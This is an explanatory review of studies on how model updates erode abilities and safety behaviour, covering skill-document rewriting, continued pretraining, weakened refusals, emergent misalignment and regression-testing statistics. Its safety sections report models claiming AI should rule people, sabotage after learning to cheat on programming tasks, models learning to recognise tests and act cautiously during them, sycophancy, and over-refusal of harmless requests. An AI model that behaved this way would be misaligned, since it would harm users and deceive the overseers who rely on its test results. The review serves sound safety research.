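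The same models then worked as agents with the rewritten documents on SkillsBench, a set of 87 automatically checked tasks in areas like office work, finance and software engineering. Because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, the researchers ran two OpenAI models repeatedly. With the rewritten documents, the pass rate of GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 39.9% to 26.7%, and that of GPT-6.1-Sol from 52.9% to 40.2%. Both models did worse in every full evaluation, 16 for Luna and four for Sol. A single evaluation had put Luna's loss at 23 points, compared with about 13 points in the repeated runs.

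More attempts did not make up for the damage. Luna solved 14 tasks at least once with the original document but never in 16 attempts with the rewritten one, and the reverse was true for only two tasks.

To find out what had disappeared, Guo and colleagues divided the original documents into 6,605 items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. They also asked each model to write ten skill documents from the topic alone. If an item appeared in all ten, the model would readily supply it by itself, while an item that appeared in none was probably the expert's own contribution. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the six models, judged which items survived the rewriting. Two other models judged the items again for 20 of the tasks and found a similar pattern.

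Across the six models and three benchmarks, 84% of the items that the models always wrote themselves survived 30 rounds, compared with only 23% of the items they never wrote. In effect, the models replaced specialist instructions with the generic advice they would have given anyway. More than half of the specialist items lost on SkillsBench had disappeared completely, and others had become partial or optional.

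Restoring the lost items showed that they mattered. The researchers removed weakened versions from the final documents and put back the original text for the specialist items, the other lost items, or both.

| Mean score over six models (%) | Original | After 30 rounds | Other items restored | Specialist items restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
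| LogicBench (logic questions) | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the specialist items recovered 8.8 of the 14.5 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other items. In the repeated runs, restoring them raised Luna's pass rate by 10.4 points and Sol's by 7.9. Even restoring every lost item did not fully recover performance, so some of the damage may come from what the models added or rearranged.

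The same procedure did even more harm to the written policies that govern customer service agents for an airline and a retailer. After 30 rewrites, Luna's pass rate on service tasks dropped from 64.0% to 25.6%, and Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. Generic text is a poor substitute for a policy because a policy contains many rules that a model can't infer from general knowledge, such as what a particular company allows.

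These chains also show how the compounding formula can fail. The average pass rate on SkillsBench had fallen by 7 points after the first rewrite, 11 after five and almost 15 after 30. If every rewrite had done the same proportional damage as the first, almost nothing would have been left by the end. Instead, the fragile items were lost early, and an agent could still solve some tasks without expert help. On LogicBench, the final documents were about as useful as no document.

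The assumption that lost answers never return was more accurate for specialist knowledge. Of the specialist items that disappeared in the first rewrite, only 6% were back after 30 rounds, compared with 30% of the other items. Each model was given only the latest document, so it had no source for recovering an expert's instruction that had already been lost. The developer can still recover the instruction if someone kept the original file.

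### Updates that leave old abilities intact

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, report much better results for a common kind of weight update. They took six OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on educational web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. The main dataset had 6 billion tokens.

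Every model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its starting value. An equivalence test, which checks whether a change is small enough to ignore, put the average change between −0.1 and +0.7 points. Five of the six models also improved on questions about news from before their original cutoff.

Those results come from a single update. To test several in a row, Öncel and colleagues divided the new pages into three six-month periods and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them in order. They scored it on news questions with macro-F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that gives each answer option equal weight.

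| News questions from | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | One combined run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| First half of 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

The model ended with almost the same score on old news as it had at the start, and it learned about as much as it did in one combined run. This is good evidence against rapid compounding, but a slow loss is still possible. Three updates that each keep 99% would leave 97%, a drop of about 0.016 on the old questions. That is close to chance variation, since one of the model's scores moved by 0.015 when the researchers retrained it to check. The old-news score also fell by 0.015 in the third round, and more updates would have shown whether that was the start of a decline.

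Many answers also changed even when average accuracy stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of true-or-false questions about old news correctly both before and after the single update, but 8.5% of its answers went from right to wrong and 8.2% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes were due to guessing. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would remove 6.8 of the 8.5 percentage points, which is too many if the update left most guesses unchanged. The model therefore probably forgot the answers to between 1.7% and 8.5% of the questions.

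A loss on one test can also go unnoticed in the average. OLMo2-7B dropped from 64% to 58% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, while its average over the 13 tests stayed at 73%. A developer who had declared everyday reasoning a protected capability would probably have rejected that update.

### Why the results differ

The breadth of the training data is probably the most important difference. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one invented fact at a time, whereas Öncel and colleagues used billions of words on a huge range of subjects. Much of that text was not new, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The new data therefore replayed much of the old data without anyone deliberately adding replay. Öncel and colleagues give this as the main reason the models improved on older news.

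Web data don't always provide enough of this protection. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulated a much longer chain of updates, using 114 months of web crawls from between 2013 and 2024, released one month at a time. Models trained only on the newest data forgot a significant amount about older crawls, and replay was essential to prevent this. Pages shared between neighbouring months may do little to preserve what a model learned from the web ten years earlier. Some of that forgetting may be harmless, since old pages contain a lot of outdated information.

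The learning rate also matters, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole contrast. Öncel and colleagues found that higher learning rates increased both new learning and forgetting, and that at the highest rates forgetting caught up with new learning. O'Neill and colleagues trained their adapters at a rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. When Öncel and colleagues trained adapters on Gemma-3-1B at $1\times10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$, the model's average score on the general tests did not fall. A learning rate that is harmless with broad data can therefore still cause damage when the data is narrow. The comparison is rough, because Gemma's average started at only 46% and had less room to fall.

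Rewriting a whole skill document to correct one line is the equivalent of taking a large step. Guo and colleagues note that the developers of another system, ACE, saw details disappear even when feedback guided the rewriting, so they made small incremental edits instead.

The experiments also differ in feedback. The models that rewrote skill documents received none, so they had no evidence that a deleted command had been useful. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates for each model and reported the best, so their headline figures leave out weaker candidates. In 18% of all the configurations they measured, the model lost more correct answers than it gained. A developer who installs every update, with no gate to reject harmful ones, would install those too.

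Feedback on new material alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. SEAL's reward measured only how well a self-edit taught the current passage, and accuracy on earlier passages declined. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for regressions on earlier tasks, which would require testing the model on those tasks during every update.

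## Do safety properties erode in the same way?

Safety properties depend on the same weights as every other ability, so an update can weaken them by accident. In tests on open models, they have often weakened much more than general knowledge or recently learned skills.

A safety property is a behaviour that keeps a system from causing harm, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest about its own work, or staying within the task the user authorized.

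To measure refusals, testers send the system a fixed list of harmful requests, and a second model judges each reply. Researchers usually call the share of harmful replies the attack success rate, but "harmful compliance" is a clearer name because many of these tests use plain requests with no trickery. A system could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it turns down. For this they use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

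Testers can measure an agent's honesty about its own work by comparing its report with a log of what it did. For instance, they might set a programming task in which one test can't pass, then count how often the agent claims that every test passed. To check that an agent stays within its task, they can put it in a simulated office, state which files and accounts it may use, and count the runs in which it uses any others. Research on erosion mostly measures refusals, which are the easiest of the three to test in bulk.

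### Harmless updates that weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data could weaken a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. This mattered in practice because Meta had released its Llama models openly and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. Later studies found the same effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics, sentiment analysis or code, and treats the loss of safety as a case of catastrophic forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two newer models after training on school mathematics.

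Those experiments tested one update at a time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured harmful compliance after each of three harmless updates. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to complete code, summarize German news and answer science questions, with 5,000 examples per task, in all six possible orders. The test consisted of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. These are the results for Llama:

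| Order of updates | Before (%) | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 5.8 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Code, science, summaries | 5.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 5.8 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, science, code | 5.8 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 5.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
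| Average | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

Every order of updates left both models less safe than at the start. Mistral already complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests before any update, and with an average of 68.7% after three. In a smaller check, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

Llama's safety losses slowed after the first update, which removed about 18% of its safe responses on average. If the next two updates had each removed the same share, harmful compliance would have reached 49% rather than 33.5%. The effect of an update also depended on what came before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance to only 10.4% when it came first, but the two orders that ended with science averaged 47.7%. A developer who tested each update separately on the original model would have underestimated the damage from some sequences.

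Meanwhile, the models kept most of what they learned in earlier updates. Their scores on the tasks from those updates fell from their peak by an average of no more than 2.3 points.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found a similar contrast when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn. A safety score that combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell only from 46.1% to 44.8%. Most of this research uses open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, several generations behind the best current systems, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in the best systems.

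In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the updates also reduced needless refusals. Before the updates, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and afterwards it refused 12.3% on average. On the companion set of truly harmful requests, compliance rose from 4.1% to 28.6%. Llama had become more willing to answer both kinds of request, though it still treated them differently. A developer who measured only over-refusal would have counted the updates as an improvement.

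Updates that don't change the weights can have similar effects. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that store their experience for later use. In one study, an agent's records of harmless tasks it had carried out made it more inclined to take unsafe actions, while records of refusals made it safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Another study found that agents became more sycophantic in new conversations when they retained users' claims from earlier ones.

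### Why refusals are fragile

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the last stage of processing, where the model turns its reading of a request into a reply. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on 100 ordinary instructions, Llama complied with 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%, and Qwen with 63.6%, up from 7.3%.

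Those runs adjusted all of the weights and also did a lot of damage to general capabilities, lowering Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training only low-rank adapters does less of this damage, so it shows the effect on safety more clearly. With adapters, 100 examples didn't increase harmful compliance, but 5,000 examples raised Llama's harmful compliance to 44.8%, while its MMLU score only fell to 65.3%.

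The researchers then translated each layer's activity into the words it made most likely. In the updated model, the preference for refusing harmful requests still grew in the middle and late layers, but the preference for complying appeared earlier and grew larger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the updated one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer almost directly determines the next word, so copying it would restore nearly any behaviour.

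*When Safety Routing Breaks* also relies on measurements of curvature. After the 100 examples, curvature in part of the last layer had increased by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, but only 1.2 for science questions. But the measure is an average of squared gradients, which tend to grow as a model gets worse at a task, so part of the increase may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

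Better evidence comes from how easily refusals return. After the 100-example update, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance down to 0%, and after the 5,000-example update, 50 were enough. Making the model begin its reply with an apology, without any retraining, cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found for facts. It also fits the explanation that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. However, a model that refused everything would also score 0%, so the test doesn't prove that the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests came back intact.

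A related proposal is that refusing depends on very few directions in the model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in each of 13 models that largely controlled whether it refused. If erosion meant losing that direction, the safest models after an update should be those that preserved it best. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by comparing ordinary training with two kinds of replay, using the same safety examples in both. One kind taught the model to give the safe responses in the examples, while the other taught it to reproduce its original output probabilities on them. The table gives the averages for Mistral over three task orders:

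| Mistral-7B | Similarity to original refusal direction | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 1.000 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary training | 0.737 | 69.6 |
| Replay of safe responses | 0.718 | 1.0 |
| Replay of original probabilities | 0.976 | 46.7 |

Ordinary training and replay of safe responses moved the refusal direction by about the same amount, yet the model given ordinary training complied with most of the harmful requests and the model given replay complied with almost none. A change in the direction is therefore a poor sign that safety has been lost. Preserving the internal structure behind refusals may still be useful, since *RefusalGuard* found that protecting it during training helped preserve safety.

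The third explanation is conflict between the old and new objectives. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the researchers selected harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one comparison, training on these raised harmful compliance to 54.2%, while random examples raised it to 83.0%. Low-conflict examples usually did less damage, but harmful compliance still exceeded 50% every time. The researchers conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. However, they selected the examples by their initial gradients, and conflict can develop during training. In the earlier two-weight example, the gradients began to conflict only after the first step.

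Ordinary training data may also conflict with refusal in a simpler way. They consist of requests followed by helpful answers, with almost no refusals, so training on them teaches the model to answer. This would explain why Llama also refused fewer harmless requests. If so, some of the lost refusals are closer to an unintended trade than to forgetting, by the distinction drawn at the start.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics seems to cause less of this erosion. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training. Average harmful compliance fell by 3.2 percentage points across six models trained by reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.8 points across two trained by supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning did less damage to unrelated abilities.

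They also offer a theoretical reason. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each kind of response $r$ by a factor $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales the total to 1. Here $g(r)$ is the chance that the response earns the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $s(r)$ is the chance that the response is safe, the change in average safety is

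$$\Delta_{\text{safety}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the original model's responses. If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. This calculation treats each request separately and assumes that training reaches the ideal result. In a real network, training on mathematics also changes the weights that handle harmful requests, and the formula leaves out that interference. The measured results are therefore better support for the claim than the theory is.

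### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow updates also cause harmful behavior outside the task they train. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

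A control experiment makes it unlikely that forgetting alone explains the misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained another model on similar insecure code, but in this data the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The two datasets contained much the same code, so the difference probably came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Also, a model that had forgotten to refuse would be more likely to fulfil harmful requests, but it wouldn't obviously volunteer harmful advice in response to innocent questions.

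Researchers later found similar effects in smaller models trained on bad medical or financial advice. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported broad misbehaviour, including sabotage, in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. This broader misbehaviour largely disappeared when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which again suggests that the model had learned something about its role as well as how to cheat.

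Giordani (2025) disputes this reading and sees the behaviour as erosion of earlier safety training. Both processes may contribute. Pu and colleagues note that the broader effect appears only under some conditions. The distinction matters to developers because a set of harmful requests can reveal lost refusals, but finding emergent misalignment also requires open-ended questions and tests of honesty in areas unrelated to the update.

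### The alignment tax

Safety training can also damage other abilities, an effect AI researchers call the alignment tax. Here safety is the target capability, and abilities such as reasoning need protection. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had trained with human feedback to follow instructions, did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a form of replay, greatly reduced these declines.

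Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar "safety tax": safety training made models that reason at length safer but less accurate at reasoning. The size of the loss varies between models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, extra safety training on about 10,000 examples lowered harmful compliance to 0% in both Llama and Qwen. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 63.1%, but Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 73.7%.

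Replaying safe responses can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which knowledge tests can miss. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, replay reduced Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 1%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Its scores on coding, summaries and science questions barely differed from those of the model without replay.

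*SafeEvo* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It tracks the refusal circuit, the group of internal components that produces refusals, during the safety training of Llama-3-8B. After several steps, the circuit's similarity to the original was about 0.60, where 1 means identical. Changing these components may disturb other abilities that use them, but this is still a hypothesis.

The alignment tax may be avoidable. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) estimated safety risk throughout fine-tuning and restricted the updates accordingly. Their models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stayed safe and performed competitively on the new tasks. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between safety and performance comes from training objectives that don't adapt to risk. The results show that a better training method can reduce the trade-off, but they don't rule out a conflict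 in larger models or on harder tasks.

### When a deployed model keeps learning

All of these experiments test a fixed version after each update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that the results of such a test stop holding once a deployed model keeps learning from its users. A developer can currently freeze a model, test it and release the same weights. If the weights change with every conversation, the model people use a month after release is not the one evaluators tested.

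Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some of the users who object to its refusals really are security professionals. If the assistant learns that people who object usually have good reasons, it will refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it. It might also learn how to exploit software from legitimate discussions, or learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. Testing more often helps only partly, because the model may learn from the tests themselves.

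The Oxford group proposes limits on how far a model may drift before a new evaluation, logs of what it learned, and separate components for stable safety behaviour and for new learning. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still in place, which could be faster than testing thousands of requests. However, a simple check that raises an alarm at any change would often give false alarms. In the evidence on refusal directions and circuits, the internal structure changed both when refusals eroded and when safety training strengthened them.

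The group acknowledges that this kind of learning isn't yet used at scale in the most advanced models. It also distinguishes changes to weights from stored memories, which a developer can delete. But the agent studies show that memories can change safety behaviour too, so an evaluation can become out of date even when the weights don't change.

### Rare failures and averages

For most capabilities, a small drop in average accuracy means slightly worse service, but for safety it can matter a great deal. Suppose a model's failure rate on harmful requests rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The share it handles safely falls only from 99.99% to 99.9%, but a service that receives a million such requests would give 1,000 harmful answers instead of 100.

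Typical tests are too small to detect rare failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 79% chance of completing a 240-request test without a failure. People who want a harmful answer can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

Averages can also hide larger losses. In the study by Cho and colleagues, average harmful compliance fell slightly after reinforcement learning, but the rate for one model with 32 billion parameters rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest test set. The average still fell because models that had started out much less safe improved a lot. A combined score such as the one in *SafeAnchor* has a similar weakness, since better truthfulness could offset lost refusals. *SafeTune* (2026) also warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary.

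A developer can reduce these problems by setting a separate limit for each serious kind of harm and testing more heavily for the most likely failures. For the most serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, one confirmed failure may matter more than any average score. This is a reason for an acceptance rule to make checks for these harms mandatory.

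## Why does testing the target capability miss regressions?

A test of the target capability contains only questions about that capability, so a loss anywhere else can't lower its score. For example, Harmon and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that learned to reason from long worked solutions, with the base model its developers had started from. On mathematics problems, 49.2% of the items went from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. But on two tests about sports and films, after a correction for guessing, 2.8% went from wrong to right and 29.0% from right to wrong.

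### Capabilities nobody tested

Researchers who study forgetting have also left some capabilities untested. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) lists what 13 earlier studies of language models measured. Nine tested factual knowledge, but none tested whether a model could still use tools, stick to what it had agreed earlier in a conversation, or work with very long documents.

CapTrack covers these abilities by sorting 28 existing benchmarks into three groups:

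- CAN covers what a model can do when the prompt is ideal. It includes knowledge, reasoning, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to rewording, unfamiliar subjects and other languages.
- WILL covers what the model does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much information it gives, and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use, long conversations and citations.

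Thede and colleagues report every result as a relative change from the original model, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as −10%. They call any loss beyond 20% catastrophic. When the original score is low, even a small drop can meet that definition, such as a fall from 10% to 7.9%.

The researchers trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical material. Instruction tuning used 60,000 examples, half of them general material meant to preserve existing abilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those from a frozen copy of the original model. Some models received DPO after instruction tuning.

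After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model looked stable on two standard benchmarks. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But its multilingual robustness, tested with school mathematics in ten languages and reading questions in six, fell by 16.4%, which is like a drop from 80% to 67%. A law firm would not have learned about this loss from the standard scores. It might accept the loss if it worked only in English, but probably not if it had clients in several countries.

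Thede and colleagues compared instruction tuning with DPO, using the same amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate for both. Instruction tuning lowered average scores by about 12.7%, and DPO lowered them by 2.7%. In a preliminary experiment, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered average scores by about 4%. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

Different model families also lost different capabilities. Legal instruction tuning reduced Llama's multilingual scores by up to 29.4% and harmed Qwen's, but left Gemma's almost intact. Gemma lost 11.3% in general knowledge and skills, compared with 4.3% for Llama, while Qwen was stable. A developer who chose tests based on Gemma's results might have left out multilingual tests, then switched to Llama and missed its worst loss.

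### Gains that cancel losses

Even a test of the right capability can hide losses in its average. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 760 | 40 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 40 | 160 |

The old and new models both score 80% on a 1,000-question test, but the new model gets 40 questions wrong that the old one got right. These negative flips make up 4% of the test, and retention is 95%, because the new model still answers 760 of those 800 questions correctly. Both models would also score 80% if 150 answers had changed from right to wrong and another 150 from wrong to right.

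*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured these flips in language models using the negative flip rate, the share of all test items that are negative flips. Yan and colleagues introduced this measure for classifiers in 2021. Echterhoff and colleagues replaced a base model with its successor, then trained a new adapter for the same task in the same way as the old one. The gains in the last column are calculated from their other figures.

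| Update | Test | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.7 | 29.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.4 | 69.8 | 2.5 | 39.9 |

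Vicuna's accuracy in mathematics rose by three points, yet the new version failed 43% of the problems the old one had solved. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that such changes matter because people learn what a system can do and rely on it. They also count cases where the new version replaces one wrong answer with another, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

They then tried to reduce the flips with more training. This moved the new adapter's predictions towards the old model's wherever the adapter predicted the wrong next token, and towards the ordinary updated model's everywhere else. On HellaSwag, negative flips from Llama 1 to Llama 2 fell from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the reduction probably came from the model making fewer mistakes. The method helped less when the new base model was much better than the old one, and in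 the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 it slightly increased negative flips on HellaSwag.

Some flips are only changes in guesses. Harmon and colleagues use the formula given at the start to subtract the losses expected from chance, and they call the remainder chance-adjusted forgetting. In the 1,000-question example, with four options per question, chance accounts for 1.3 of the 4 percentage points lost. The correction subtracts the same amount from the gains, so the net change stays at zero. For the Llama update, it removes about 2.5 of the 10.3 points lost on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, but 6.3 of the 11.6 points lost on PIQA, which has two. More than half of the apparent losses on PIQA might therefore be changes in guesses.

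Losses and gains can still cancel out after this correction. When other developers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small set of reasoning examples to make s1.1, the share of history, law and social science questions it seemed to know stayed at 78.9%, even though it lost 5.4% and gained 5.3%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* reports a similar balance, with 3.56% and 3.61% of answers flipping in opposite directions.

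Across almost 30 comparisons, Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on a broad mix of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on mathematics or code. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model, lost 28.8% of all items and gained 4.2%, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict *RL's Razor*. But the models they compared also differed in starting point, data and amount of training, so Shenfeld and colleagues' controlled experiments are better evidence about the effect of the training method.

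### Scores that vary by chance

A language model often picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose an unchanged model takes a test of 1,000 questions. It has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, and it always gives the same answers to the rest. On average, a second run will show 50 negative flips and 50 gains. The difference between the two total scores will have a standard deviation, or typical size, of one percentage point.

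Harmon and colleagues measured this kind of variation by comparing each pair of models at least three times, changing the random seeds but not the models' weights. Their estimates of overall forgetting usually had a standard deviation of half a point or less, but estimates for narrower subjects varied much more. OpenThinker-7B lost 13.3% of the items about sports and films on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A developer who ran that comparison once could easily have seen 9% or 18%.

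Harmon and colleagues' study includes an approximate control, INTELLECT-2, which came from further reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B. They suspect that this training left the model largely unchanged, yet 4.0% of its answers to mathematics problems went from right to wrong and 6.1% went from wrong to right. If their suspicion is correct, many of those changes were random.

Repeated runs can separate stable losses from random ones. Harmon and colleagues also counted losses only when two runs agreed both before and after training. This produced much the same pattern as their correction for guessing, which suggests that most of the forgetting they report is not noise. A developer can also run the current model twice, count how many answers flip between runs, and see how many more flip with the candidate model.

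Thede and colleagues instead made the models always choose the most probable word. This removes most of the variation between runs, but a test still contains only a sample of the questions users might ask. For a test of $N$ questions with $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

If an updated model newly fails 40 of 1,000 questions and newly passes 40 others, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points. An observed drop must then exceed about 1.8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The test would detect a true loss of one point only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 6,300 questions.

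This makes a slow decline over many updates especially hard to notice. If a model lost 1% of its remaining correct answers with each update, a 1,000-question test would fail to detect most of the individual losses.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually test several candidates, trained with different learning rates, datasets and stopping points, and keep the one with the highest score. That candidate is probably better than average, but chance probably also raised its score, so the score tends to overstate the candidate's gain. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

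Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current model, and random error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring candidate will appear 1.9 points better on average. With 100 candidates, the apparent gain will be 2.5 points. If the candidates' true gains also vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 20 will show an average gain of 2.6 points, only half of which will be real.

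Overestimating a gain can make a harmful update seem worthwhile. For example, a developer might accept a one-point loss in Hindi for an apparent 2.6-point gain in coding, then find that coding improved by only 1.3 points.

Selection can also hide losses in protected capabilities. Suppose each of the 20 candidates truly loses three points on a protected test, the developer tolerates an observed loss of up to two points, and the random error is again one point. Each candidate has a 16% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes, even though every candidate should fail. The chance of at least one passing is usually lower than this because the candidates face the same questions and so share some of the error.

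Testing the chosen candidate again on new questions removes this selection bias, as long as the developer doesn't test another candidate on them each time one fails, which would turn the new questions into another round of selection.

### Answers that change in form

A multiple-choice test records only which option the model picks, so the score can stay the same while the model's ordinary answers change a lot. The figures below from Thede and colleagues show relative changes after instruction tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

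| Relative change (%) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Coverage of key points in the answer | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

Llama's knowledge and skills fell by only 4.3%, but its answers became more than a third shorter. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers can be an improvement in some settings. But coverage also fell, meaning the answers left out more of the points in the reference answers, and that is harder to defend. Applying DPO afterwards raised Llama's coverage to 4.8% above its original level.

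Willingness to answer changed as well. Thede and colleagues cut off the end of a set of long prompts, including the question, and measured how often the models still tried to respond. After instruction tuning, Gemma's rate fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%, because both refused more often. Not all of this was necessarily harmful, since refusing to guess at a missing question can be sensible, though asking the user for it would be better. DPO had a more worrying effect on Llama, whose refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. An update that seems mild on average can therefore still weaken a safety property.

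Standard tests often deliberately suppress changes in the form of a model's answers. Harmon and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to write their final choice in an exact format on the last line, and gave base models worked examples to copy. This measures knowledge well, but it shows little about how the model answers people who give no such instructions.

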